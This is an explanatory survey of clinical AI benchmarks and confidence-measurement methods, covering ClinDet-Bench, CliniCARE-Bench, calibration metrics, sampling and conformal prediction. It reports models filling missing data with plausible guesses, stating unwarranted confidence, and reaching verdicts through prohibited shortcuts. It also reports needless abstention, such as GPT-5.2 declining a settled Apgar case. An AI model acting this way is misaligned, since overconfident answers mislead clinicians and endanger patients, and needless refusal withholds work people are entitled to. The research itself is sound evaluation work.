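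Nobody knows whether any of these patients has diabetes, yet only two of the cases call for holding back. Suppose a clinic offers anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, to everyone who scores 2 or more. The first patient's stroke is enough to reach that threshold, so waiting for a diabetes test would delay treatment and could not change the decision. The clinic's rule is hypothetical, since Watanabe and colleagues use the threshold only to define high risk. A doctor would also consider the risk of bleeding before prescribing, which is assessed with separate scores.

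A physician with ten years' experience wrote the 94 cases in ClinDet-Bench, which cover 16 scoring systems. In 32 cases the information is complete. In another 30, some information is missing but the rest is enough to settle the answer, and in the other 32, the missing information leaves the answer open. The researchers tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly, so the models' mistakes are unlikely to come from not knowing the scoring rules.

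The models did almost perfectly when the information was complete. The next table shows how often four of them responded correctly on the incomplete cases. The cautious prompt told the model to think step by step, warned it that mistakes could have extreme consequences, and urged it to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure.

| Model | Settled cases, plain prompt | Settled cases, cautious prompt | Open cases, plain prompt | Open cases, cautious prompt |
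|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts that did better on the open cases tended to do worse on the settled ones (rank correlation −0.45). They conclude that prompting changes how readily a model abstains in general, without helping it recognise which cases call for abstention, and that fewer premature judgments inevitably mean more needless abstention. Llama 4 Maverick fits that description, but the trade-off seems less strict than they suggest, because the cautious prompt improved all eight models on the open cases and six of them did no worse on the settled ones. Even in the best result, though, the model still gave a firm answer to one open case in seven.

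The physician also classified the 125 errors that the models made when asked to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a missing item with a plausible value. In one case, a man had acute pancreatitis, which would count as severe if he scored 3 or more. The four known items gave him no points, and four blood results were missing. Gemini 3 Pro answered that he did not meet the criterion, reasoning that at least three of the missing results would have to be abnormal and that this was unlikely. That estimate may have been right, but these are routine blood tests that a hospital could have run.

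Eighteen errors came from treating any missing information as a reason not to answer. For example, GPT-5.2 assessed a newborn with the Apgar score, for which 7 or more counts as normal. The known items already added up to 7, and the missing one, muscle tone, could not lower the total, but GPT-5.2 answered that it could not determine the result.

This method gives developers an answer key that they can prove correct, which is rare in medicine. However, it works only where doctors have agreed on a points system, which most diagnoses lack, and it treats a very unlikely value the same as a likely one. The case descriptions also contain all the available information, whereas in a hospital a fact that seems to be missing may be in last year's discharge summary.

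### Searching a real record

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell what a patient's record does and does not establish. The team came mainly from the company Scale AI, with co-authors at Stanford and other universities. Each of the benchmark's 25 scenarios is a question that hospital staff might ask when reviewing past care, such as whether a stroke patient received treatment within the target time. Each scenario applies to 30 patients, which makes 750 cases. The records come from MIMIC-IV, an anonymised hospital database that also supplied the cases for MIRA.

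The agent receives a question and a patient number. It then has to look up laboratory results, notes, medicines and scans, work out the order of events, and consult the relevant guideline. The software logs every step. At the end, the agent must return one of four verdicts:

- *Yes*
- *No*
- *Indeterminate: Lack of Data*, when evidence that the question requires is absent or unreliable
- *Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous*, when the evidence is there but supports more than one defensible reading

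The two indeterminate verdicts would lead to different handovers. If data are lacking, someone may be able to order a test or find a document. If the case is ambiguous, more searching won't help, and the case needs an expert's judgment.

In one scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. It compares the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, with the levels after the scan. A rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the usual level, counts as injury. One high reading is enough for a *Yes*, but a *No* requires at least two readings because a single normal one might have missed the peak. A patient with only one normal reading therefore belongs under *Lack of Data*. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, creatinine no longer reflects how well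 their own kidneys work, so the case is *Medically Ambiguous* however many readings there are.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on all 750 cases. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Over-commitment, here the share of indeterminate cases in which a system answered *Yes* or *No*, ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%. Over-abstention, the share of settled cases in which it returned an indeterminate verdict, ranged from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system's over-commitment rate was higher than its over-abstention rate. The table gives the results for six of the systems.

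| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Accuracy without prohibited shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 57.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 53.1% |

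The last column counts a correct verdict only if the system reached it without doing anything that clinicians had ruled out for that scenario, such as concluding that something happened from an administrative code alone, or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. This requirement lowered the systems' scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment but lost the most, about one in five of its correct verdicts, because many of its firm answers were right for poor reasons.

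This matters for autonomy because a shortcut that gives the right answer for these patients may give the wrong one in a hospital that records things differently. The size of the loss is less certain than the accuracy figures because it depends on an LLM's grading of each investigation. Five LLM judges grading the same work disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria.

Neither more reasoning effort nor repeated questioning helped much. On a subset of 148 cases, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high increased its accuracy by less than one point. The researchers also ran five systems three times on each of those cases. Each system returned the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5–20.9% of cases, so a hospital checking for inconsistent answers would have missed those errors.

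Average accuracy also varied greatly between scenarios. It was 91.7% for judging whether end-of-life care had matched the patient's documented wishes, and 37.1% for a scenario based on CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first in at least one scenario. With only 30 cases per scenario, some of this is chance. Even so, a hospital that wants to automate one kind of decision would learn little from the overall ranking.

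### A patient with cirrhosis

One case shows how a system can find most of the evidence and still reach a verdict that the record doesn't support. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the clinical details in a shorter article, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*. A patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) entered hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion that develops when a failing liver lets toxins build up. It almost always has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. The question was whether the record contained a trigger and whether the hospital had checked for the other likely ones.

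The systems found plausible triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and arrived with abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and an infection of that fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger. Doctors test for it by drawing a sample with a needle. Nobody did this during the admission, so there is no way to establish whether the fluid was infected, and the reference verdict is *Lack of Data*.

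Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict, twelve of them *Yes* and one *No*. Their stated confidence ranged from 78% to 100%. A hospital that accepted only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would still have accepted six of the thirteen. Seven systems treated the infection as ruled out based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which examines the fluid in the abdomen. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the hospital had failed to investigate an important possibility, but still answered *No*.

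Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus returned the right verdict, with stated confidences of 0%, 95% and 50%. They avoided the prohibited shortcuts, but their work met none of the requirements for a proper investigation. On a test that scored only the verdict, they would look like the most careful of the 16 systems, but there is little evidence that they were.

The twelve agents that answered *Yes* had some grounds for doing so. A patient who stops this medicine and becomes confused has an obvious trigger, and many doctors would say so. The agents also saw only the question, while whoever set the reference answer had detailed rules for each verdict, so an agent could lose marks for failing to guess how strict those rules were. Even so, ruling out an infection without the test for it was unsafe on any reading of the question. In a live case, the right response would have been to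 ask for the sample while the patient was still in hospital.

### Setting the reference answer when clinicians disagree

All these error rates depend on the reference answers, which clinicians don't always agree on. Chatrath and colleagues had two clinicians independently review the same 25 cases, one from each scenario. The clinicians agreed on 80% of the verdicts.

The team tried to settle as much as possible before anyone looked at a patient. Two clinicians reviewed each scenario and revised its thresholds, time limits, exclusions and criteria for calling a case ambiguous. This handles disagreement efficiently, because the clinicians argue about a rule once instead of about 30 patients.

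Three AI systems, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then applied the rules to each of the 750 cases. Unlike the contestants, they could see the full rules. All three agreed on 556 cases. They split two to one on 183, and the majority verdict became the reference. In the other 11, each gave a different verdict and clinicians decided.

To check the results, clinicians reviewed 75 of the cases. The systems had reached no majority in five of them. In the other 70, the clinician agreed with the reference 64 times (91%), including all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If the same proportion held for all 183 split cases, a clinician would reject the reference in about 46 of them, or 6% of the benchmark. The error rate for unanimous cases could still be as high as about 6%, because 46 is a small sample.

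This uncertainty is too large to tell whether GPT-5.5 is really better than Claude Opus 5, which scored half a point lower. If most of the doubtful references were indeterminate verdicts, they could also explain much of the apparent error of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which over-committed in 32 cases. They couldn't explain the 83 cases in which MiniMax M3 over-committed.

Using AI to set the reference answers can also hide errors. If all three systems misread a record in the same way, they agree, and a clinician will probably never see the case. The clinicians who checked the sample worked from the systems' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could easily have missed whatever all three systems had missed. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the check was not truly independent, but defend the arrangement by arguing that it left data extraction to the models and medical judgment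 to the clinicians.

LLMs tend to commit to an answer too readily, which is the fault the benchmark is meant to detect, and the three that labelled the cases may have done so too. If they did, some cases that should be indeterminate have *Yes* or *No* as their reference answer, and a system that rightly held back on them would be marked as over-abstaining. Giving the labellers the full rules must have reduced this problem. In the cirrhosis case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered *Yes* when tested, but presumably at least one of them chose *Lack of Data* when labelling with the full rules.

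GPT-5.5 helped set the reference answers and came first among the models scored against them. It also graded much of the supporting evidence. These roles may have favoured it, but there are reasons to doubt that they decided the result. GPT-5.5 had only one of the three votes on the reference answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had one, finished seventh. The reference answers also agreed with each of the two clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other. It would still be safer to exclude the labelling models from the competition, or at least report their scores separately.

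If a benchmark is meant to support autonomous decisions, clinicians should probably review every case on which the labellers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, and search the records themselves. In CliniCARE-Bench, that would mean 194 disputed cases, which is a lot of work but manageable. If one reviewer overlooked a test result, discussion will settle the disagreement. If the rule was vague, the developers should rewrite it and mark the affected cases again.

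Sometimes two clinicians read the same evidence, apply the same rule and still reach different conclusions. A majority vote would hide the fact that competent people disagree, which is the most useful thing to know about the case. Labelling it *Medically Ambiguous* records this disagreement in the benchmark and rewards a system for handing the case over. However, a doctor working alone would decide many such cases, so a system held to this standard will refer more patients than a doctor would. That extra caution seems reasonable when the system has no supervisor, provided that someone is available to take the referrals.

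### Mixing settled and open cases

If every case in a benchmark calls for abstention, a program can do well by always abstaining. Such a program would score 100% on the altered questions in CLEAR or MedQAbstain without reading them, but it would get every original question wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore test models on both versions.

CliniCARE-Bench includes both indeterminate and settled cases. Its published rates imply 600 settled cases and 150 indeterminate ones, of which 123 are *Lack of Data* and 27 are *Medically Ambiguous*. A program that always answered *Lack of Data* would be 16.4% accurate, with an over-commitment rate of zero but an over-abstention rate of 100%.

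A developer who mixes the cases also has to report the two error rates separately, because accuracy alone can hide a failure to hold back. A system that never held back but got all 600 settled cases right would have an accuracy of 80%, higher than that of any real system in the study, even though it would give a firm answer in all 150 cases where it shouldn't.

The settled and open cases should also look alike. If every open case were short and every settled one long, a model could succeed by abstaining whenever the text was short. In ClinDet-Bench, 30 of the 62 incomplete cases have a definite answer, so a model can't succeed by abstaining whenever information is missing. The CHADS₂ patients with an unknown diabetes status also include both settled and open cases, so a model that reacts only to the missing status will get some of them wrong.

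The share of indeterminate cases also matters when a hospital applies the results. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, and warn that their mix does not reflect how common such cases are in practice. Claude Opus 5 over-committed in 48 of the 150 indeterminate cases and over-abstained in 63 of the 600 settled ones. Suppose that only 2% of a hospital's cases are indeterminate and that the same error rates apply. In 1,000 cases, the system would give about 6 unjustified firm answers and needlessly hold back about 103 times. Over-commitment has the higher error rate, but over-abstention would create most of the extra work for staff. The hospital therefore has to find out how often its own records leave the question open, for instance by having clinicians review a random sample.

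## Obtaining a confidence figure and checking it

CliniCARE-Bench and similar tests record whether a system abstains, but a hospital also has to choose how much doubt it will accept. To set a threshold for handing over a case, the hospital needs a confidence figure that tends to be lower when the system's answer is wrong.

Developers have four main ways to measure a model's confidence. One uses tokens, the words and pieces of words that an LLM builds its text from.

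| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A question, the model's answer and a request for a rating | A number from 0 to 100 | Text only | Nearly every answer gets a high number |
| Token probability | A question, asked once | The probability the model assigned to the tokens it chose | Probabilities from the developer, or an open model | The figure reflects wording as well as medicine |
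| Repeated sampling | The same question, asked 5 to 20 times | The degree of agreement among the answers | Text only, at several times the cost | It misses errors the model makes every time |
| Conformal prediction | A score for each possible answer, plus a few hundred solved cases | A set of plausible answers | Whatever the score requires | Its guarantee covers the average case only |

### Three measures of a confidence figure

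Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the share of answers that the bin contains:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score doesn't use bins. Each answer's result is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the average of (confidence − result)². Lower is better for both measures.

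The accuracy–rejection curve concerns handover more directly. The tester removes the least confident answers first, as if handing those cases over, and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share removed. The risk–coverage curve shows the same information, but plots error against the share decided. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve is the average accuracy across all amounts of handover, so a larger area is better.

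Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence, and gets 45 of the first group and 24 of the second right. Accuracy is 75% in the first group, 0.15 below the stated confidence, and 60% in the second, which matches the stated confidence. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The Brier score is the average squared error. Each right answer at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, while at 60% confidence the values are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors add up to 22.2, so the Brier score is 0.222.

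Suppose another system gives the same 100 answers, each with a confidence of 69%. Since 69 of the answers are right, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.214. Both scores are better than the first system's, but the hospital can't use the confidence figures to choose which cases to hand over. Because the figures are all the same, it has to accept all of the answers or none.

| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | Area under accuracy–rejection curve |
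|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.736 |
| 90% relabelled as 75% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.736 |
| Always 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.690 |

Handing over the first system's 40 less confident cases raises accuracy on the rest from 69% to 75%. A hospital that knows the system's record can also easily correct its overconfidence by reading "90%" as "75%", which leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Relabelling cannot rank cases that all have the same figure. The order matters more than calibration for choosing which cases to hand over, but the hospital still needs calibration to know how many errors a threshold will let through.

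Medical studies usually measure this ordering with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For confidence, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless figure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The first system in the example scores only 0.58.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had similar Brier scores for their chosen diagnoses (0.104 and 0.109) but very different ECEs (0.25 and 0.08). A model can have such a large ECE and such a low Brier score only if most of its answers are right and its confidence is too low. Claude was therefore almost certainly underconfident, which sends doctors cases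 they didn't need to see. Overconfidence of the same size would have produced the same ECE but let errors reach patients.

### Asking the model

Stated confidence is the only one of these figures that a doctor using an ordinary chatbot can get with a single extra question. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six models, using 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 100.

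Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest average ECEs, at 0.060 and 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration (0.094) because it was overconfident. ECE varied even more between specialties than between models, averaging 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A hospital that relied on one overall figure would miss these differences between specialties.

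The differences between specialties are somewhat uncertain. With only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of perhaps 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, so the result for skin is about as good as the test can show. Boie and colleagues also did not control for question difficulty.

A larger problem is that a model can do well on this test without its confidence figures being useful. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 91.1% across the specialties, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If it had stated 91% confidence for every answer, its average ECE would have been at most about 0.04, lower than that of any of the six models. The study therefore supports the claim that models are often overconfident, but a hospital can't use it to determine which model would hand over the right cases.

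Some models give almost constant confidence figures. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a 2026 study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of 2,298 images. GPT-4o mostly gave high confidence figures when it reported a fracture and low ones when it didn't, so the figures repeated its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong. All three are old models.

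Newer models don't always do better. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (January 2026) found no significant correlation between stated confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a 2026 study of heart attack detection, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% for correct readings and 92.7% for incorrect ones. Its Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%, a difference too small to help much in deciding which ECGs a cardiologist should see.

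Training may be partly responsible for poor calibration. *Position* (2026), a paper on getting models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that calibration can get worse during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It proposes training models to predict how often they will be right when they answer the same question repeatedly. Developers would need questions with known answers to do this, and these are hardest to find where doctors disagree.

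### Reading token probabilities

Before producing each token, an LLM calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. If the model gave "B" a probability of 0.55 and "C" 0.40, the answer was a close call, even if the text that follows sounds certain.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models answering 2,522 MedQA questions. The confidence figures the models stated were nearly all multiples of five above 80. Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the AUROC was 0.87 for token probability and 0.70 for stated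 confidence.

Based on the published rates, at the thresholds that best separated right from wrong answers, GPT-4o would have decided about 72% of the questions using token probability, with 2% of those answers wrong. Using stated confidence, it would have decided about 62%, with 5% wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions, so results on new ones would probably be a little worse. Token probability's advantage hardly shows in the Brier scores, which were 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so stating 89% confidence for every answer would also have scored about 0.10.

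Not every developer makes these probabilities available, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. A hospital that buys access to a closed model may therefore be unable to use the better figure.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), however, cites a 2023 study in which the stated confidence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was better calibrated than their token probabilities on general-knowledge questions, with an ECE up to 50% lower. Both results may be correct, because a badly calibrated figure can still rank answers usefully. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities become less reliable after training on human feedback, which most chatbots receive. Bentegeac and colleagues' best threshold for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, so a hospital using it would have had to distinguish between confidence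 figures that were all close to 100%.

Token probability is also harder to interpret when the model answers in free text. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the model divides its probability between them, so either phrase may get a low probability even when the diagnosis is not in doubt.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested the method on the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. Here AUROC measured how well the confidence figures separated patients who had the disease from those who didn't. The average was 0.50 for token probability and 0.51 for stated confidence, about what random guessing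 would give.

A conventional classifier trained on the same measurements did better for all three diseases. A classifier trained on the LLMs' internal representations of the patients came close to the conventional one for sepsis. The LLMs had therefore retained useful information about these patients that neither confidence figure conveyed. Extracting it required an open model and hundreds of patients with expert-confirmed diagnoses, and a hospital with such data could use the conventional classifier anyway. Both LLMs are now old, so the result is weaker evidence about current models.

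Another approach is to build a system that produces probabilities from the start. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, which gives a probability for every available option at each step. It diagnosed 546 emergency admissions with 86.5% accuracy in a median of 2.2 seconds, while LLM agents took over 90 seconds and scored 86.1–91.7%. With such a system, there is no need to extract a figure from text, but a hospital would still have to check the probabilities against outcomes.

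### Sampling repeated answers

LLMs choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A tester can ask the question 20 times and use the share of answers that agree as a confidence figure. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as agreement, and then measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups.

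In *Mind the Gap*, presented at the language-processing conference EACL, Testoni and Calixto (2026) benchmarked ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy was the best of the methods they compared. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, semantic entropy based on ten answers had an AUROC of 0.84 in the common specialties, compared with 0.66 for average token probability. Its ECE was also lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.17.

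Generating the extra answers adds time and expense, so Testoni and Calixto looked for a signal that needs only one answer per question. They used the reasoning that some models write out before answering, measuring its length and counting its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait". A simple formula based on these measures reached an AUROC of 0.79 for one model. The formula had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers to 40% of the questions, and it helped the other reasoning model less, especially in the less common specialties.

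No model had the best figures everywhere. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, yet it got only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right and was poorly calibrated. To use it safely, a hospital would have to pass a large share of its cases to clinicians. GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology but 0.75 in neurology, although its accuracy was similar in both.

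In speech and language pathology, every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's confidence was no better than chance. Since GPT-4.1 scored at least 87% in every other specialty, problems with the questions or their answer key may partly explain these results.

Sampling also misses errors that a model repeats every time, as Chatrath and colleagues found in CliniCARE-Bench. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, asking each question 20 times. The study compared stated confidence with agreement among the answers. It also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of answers choosing an option by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 answers choose the same diagnosis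 with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score is 0.6 × 80 = 48%.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC, confidence stated once | AUROC, agreement among 20 answers | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

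GPT-4o gave much the same answers from one run to the next, with a kappa of 0.77–0.79 (1 is perfect agreement), nearly as high as Gemini 3 Pro's. But even its most common answer for each case was right in only 44 of the 94 cases. A clinic that judged reliability by consistency would have trusted the two models about equally.

For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement was clearly better than a single stated figure, which was close to useless. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one stated figure did at least as well as agreement among 20 answers, which takes about 20 times as much computation. Han and colleagues favour the combined score, but their study, with 94 cases, is too small to show that it ranks cases better than agreement alone. The combined score also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5 and Claude, but this is weak evidence in its favour. It multiplies two numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number, and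 lowering an overconfident model's figures improves its calibration even if the new figures contain no extra information.

Models also make consistent errors on text questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which normally suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. When confidence was measured by agreement between answers over 15 runs, all the leading models were overconfident.

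Most of the physicians had missed each of 20 questions. On eight of those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of its 15 runs. Handing these eight questions to a doctor might not have helped much. Errors that a doctor would have caught are more worrying for a hospital.

Missing information causes a related problem, because a model that fills a gap in the record with the same plausible guess each time will give answers that agree. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 confidence methods, 16 of which need access to a model's internals, on 583 cases. They revealed each case in stages, from one exchange or sentence to the full history. Some stated-confidence methods did better on conversations between doctors and patients, while token and sampling methods did better on exam-style reports, so a ranking from one kind of data may not hold for another.

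Ren and colleagues argue that a diagnosis can fit everything a patient has said and still rest on too little evidence. Their method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and has the model check which the patient has reported, which are missing and which contradict the diagnosis. On one set of conversations, its AUROC was on average 0.129 higher than those of the 27 other methods. Unlike a percentage alone, MedConf also gives the clinician who takes over a list of what to ask next.

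### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of answers with a known success rate. Testoni and Calixto's version works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer each one 20 times.
2. Score each question as 1 minus the share of answers that were correct. If 17 of 20 were correct, the score is 0.15.
3. Sort the scores and find the value that 90% of them do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.65.
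4. For a new question, include every option whose own score is 0.65 or less, which means every option that the model chose at least 7 times out of 20.

If the model chooses one diagnosis 18 times, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it chooses two diagnoses 10 times each, the set contains both, and the hospital can hand the case over.

The inclusion rate, the share of sets that contain the right answer, is guaranteed to be at least 90% on average if the new cases come from the same population as the solved ones. This holds even for a poor model, which will produce larger sets.

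The guarantee does not apply to individual patients. If nine in ten of a clinic's patients are young and the rest are old, a system whose sets always included the right answer for the young and never for the old would still have an inclusion rate of 90%. The guarantee also stops holding when the population changes, such as when the system moves to another hospital or a flu epidemic starts, unless the developer collects new cases and repeats the calculation.

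A 90% inclusion rate also does not guarantee that a system is right in 90% of the cases it decides alone. Suppose a system produces single-answer sets for 80 of 100 cases and lists every option for the other 20. Those 20 sets must include the right answer, so all 10 misses permitted by the 90% rate could fall among the other 80 cases. The system's selective risk, which is its error rate on the cases it decides alone, would then be 12.5%. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rate among single-answer sets separately.

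In practice, even the average can fall short of the target. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% with three models on six common specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8%, with an average of 1.18 answers per set, and the medical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1%, with an average of 1.40. Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5% on 870 questions. That shortfall is probably too large to be due to chance, so the solved questions and the test questions may have differed.

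OpenBioLLM's inclusion rate was 86.2% in infectious diseases. With 145 questions, this could be due to chance, but the guarantee would also allow a real shortfall in one specialty. A hospital that wants a 90% inclusion rate for patients with infections needs enough solved infection cases to set a separate threshold for them.

### Confidence in a simulated emergency

Most of these studies collect a confidence figure once, about a fixed question. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, tracked confidence as a case unfolded. They connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training simulation in which a virtual patient gets better or worse in real time, and let it choose the questions, tests and treatments. The agent ran each of four cases (pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar) 60 times. In the three emergency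 room cases, it stabilised the patient in 95.0% of runs, compared with 89.3% for medical students, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as theirs.

During each run, a separate prompt asked the model to divide 100% among four possible diagnoses. The Mack Institute, the Wharton School research centre that funded the work, reports that confidence tracked performance surprisingly well. When the model gave the true diagnosis a probability below 40%, its leading diagnosis was right at 45.8% of steps. It was right at 86.3% of steps when that probability was between 40% and 60%, and at every step when it was above 60%.

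But the perfect result above 60% was inevitable, because Meincke and colleagues grouped the steps by the probability of the *true* diagnosis, and any diagnosis with more than half of the total must be the leading one. If the agent had given 90% to sepsis and 10% to pneumonia when the patient had pneumonia, they would have counted the step as low confidence, even though the agent was confident in the wrong diagnosis. An ordinary calibration check groups the steps by the probability of the leading diagnosis, which is also the only figure a hospital would have before it knew the answer.

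The spread of the agent's probabilities is better evidence because it can be measured without knowing the true diagnosis. Entropy measures this spread, and in this study it runs from 0 bits for complete certainty to 2 bits for four equally likely diagnoses. The agent's final entropy averaged 0.31 bits for low blood sugar, 0.75 for heart failure, 0.81 for stroke and 1.12 for pneumonia. The pneumonia case also produced 27 of the agent's 31 wrong diagnoses in the emergency room, so a rule that referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor would have sent the one the agent most often got wrong.

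The agent's uncertainty would have helped much less in deciding which pneumonia runs to trust. Within that case, uncertainty fell by 0.26 bits in the correct runs and 0.18 bits in the incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the errors were also debatable, since the agent often recognised the pneumonia but chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that pneumonia can cause, as the better description. Meincke and colleagues caution that a choice among four diagnoses does not show that LLMs are well calibrated in open-ended reasoning, and they do not recommend leaving patients with an unsupervised model. Only one case produced frequent errors, so the study can't establish how well the agent's uncertainty would identify difficult patients in general.

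## Scoring answers so that guessing does not pay

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so abstaining lowers a system's score and developers have little reason to build systems that abstain. A benchmark can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines how sure a system should be before it answers.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

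The best-known account of the problem is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The paper compares an LLM to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

Guessing raises a system's expected score on MedQA and on any other benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. This is true however the system works. Even one that searches the medical literature before answering will score higher on average by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

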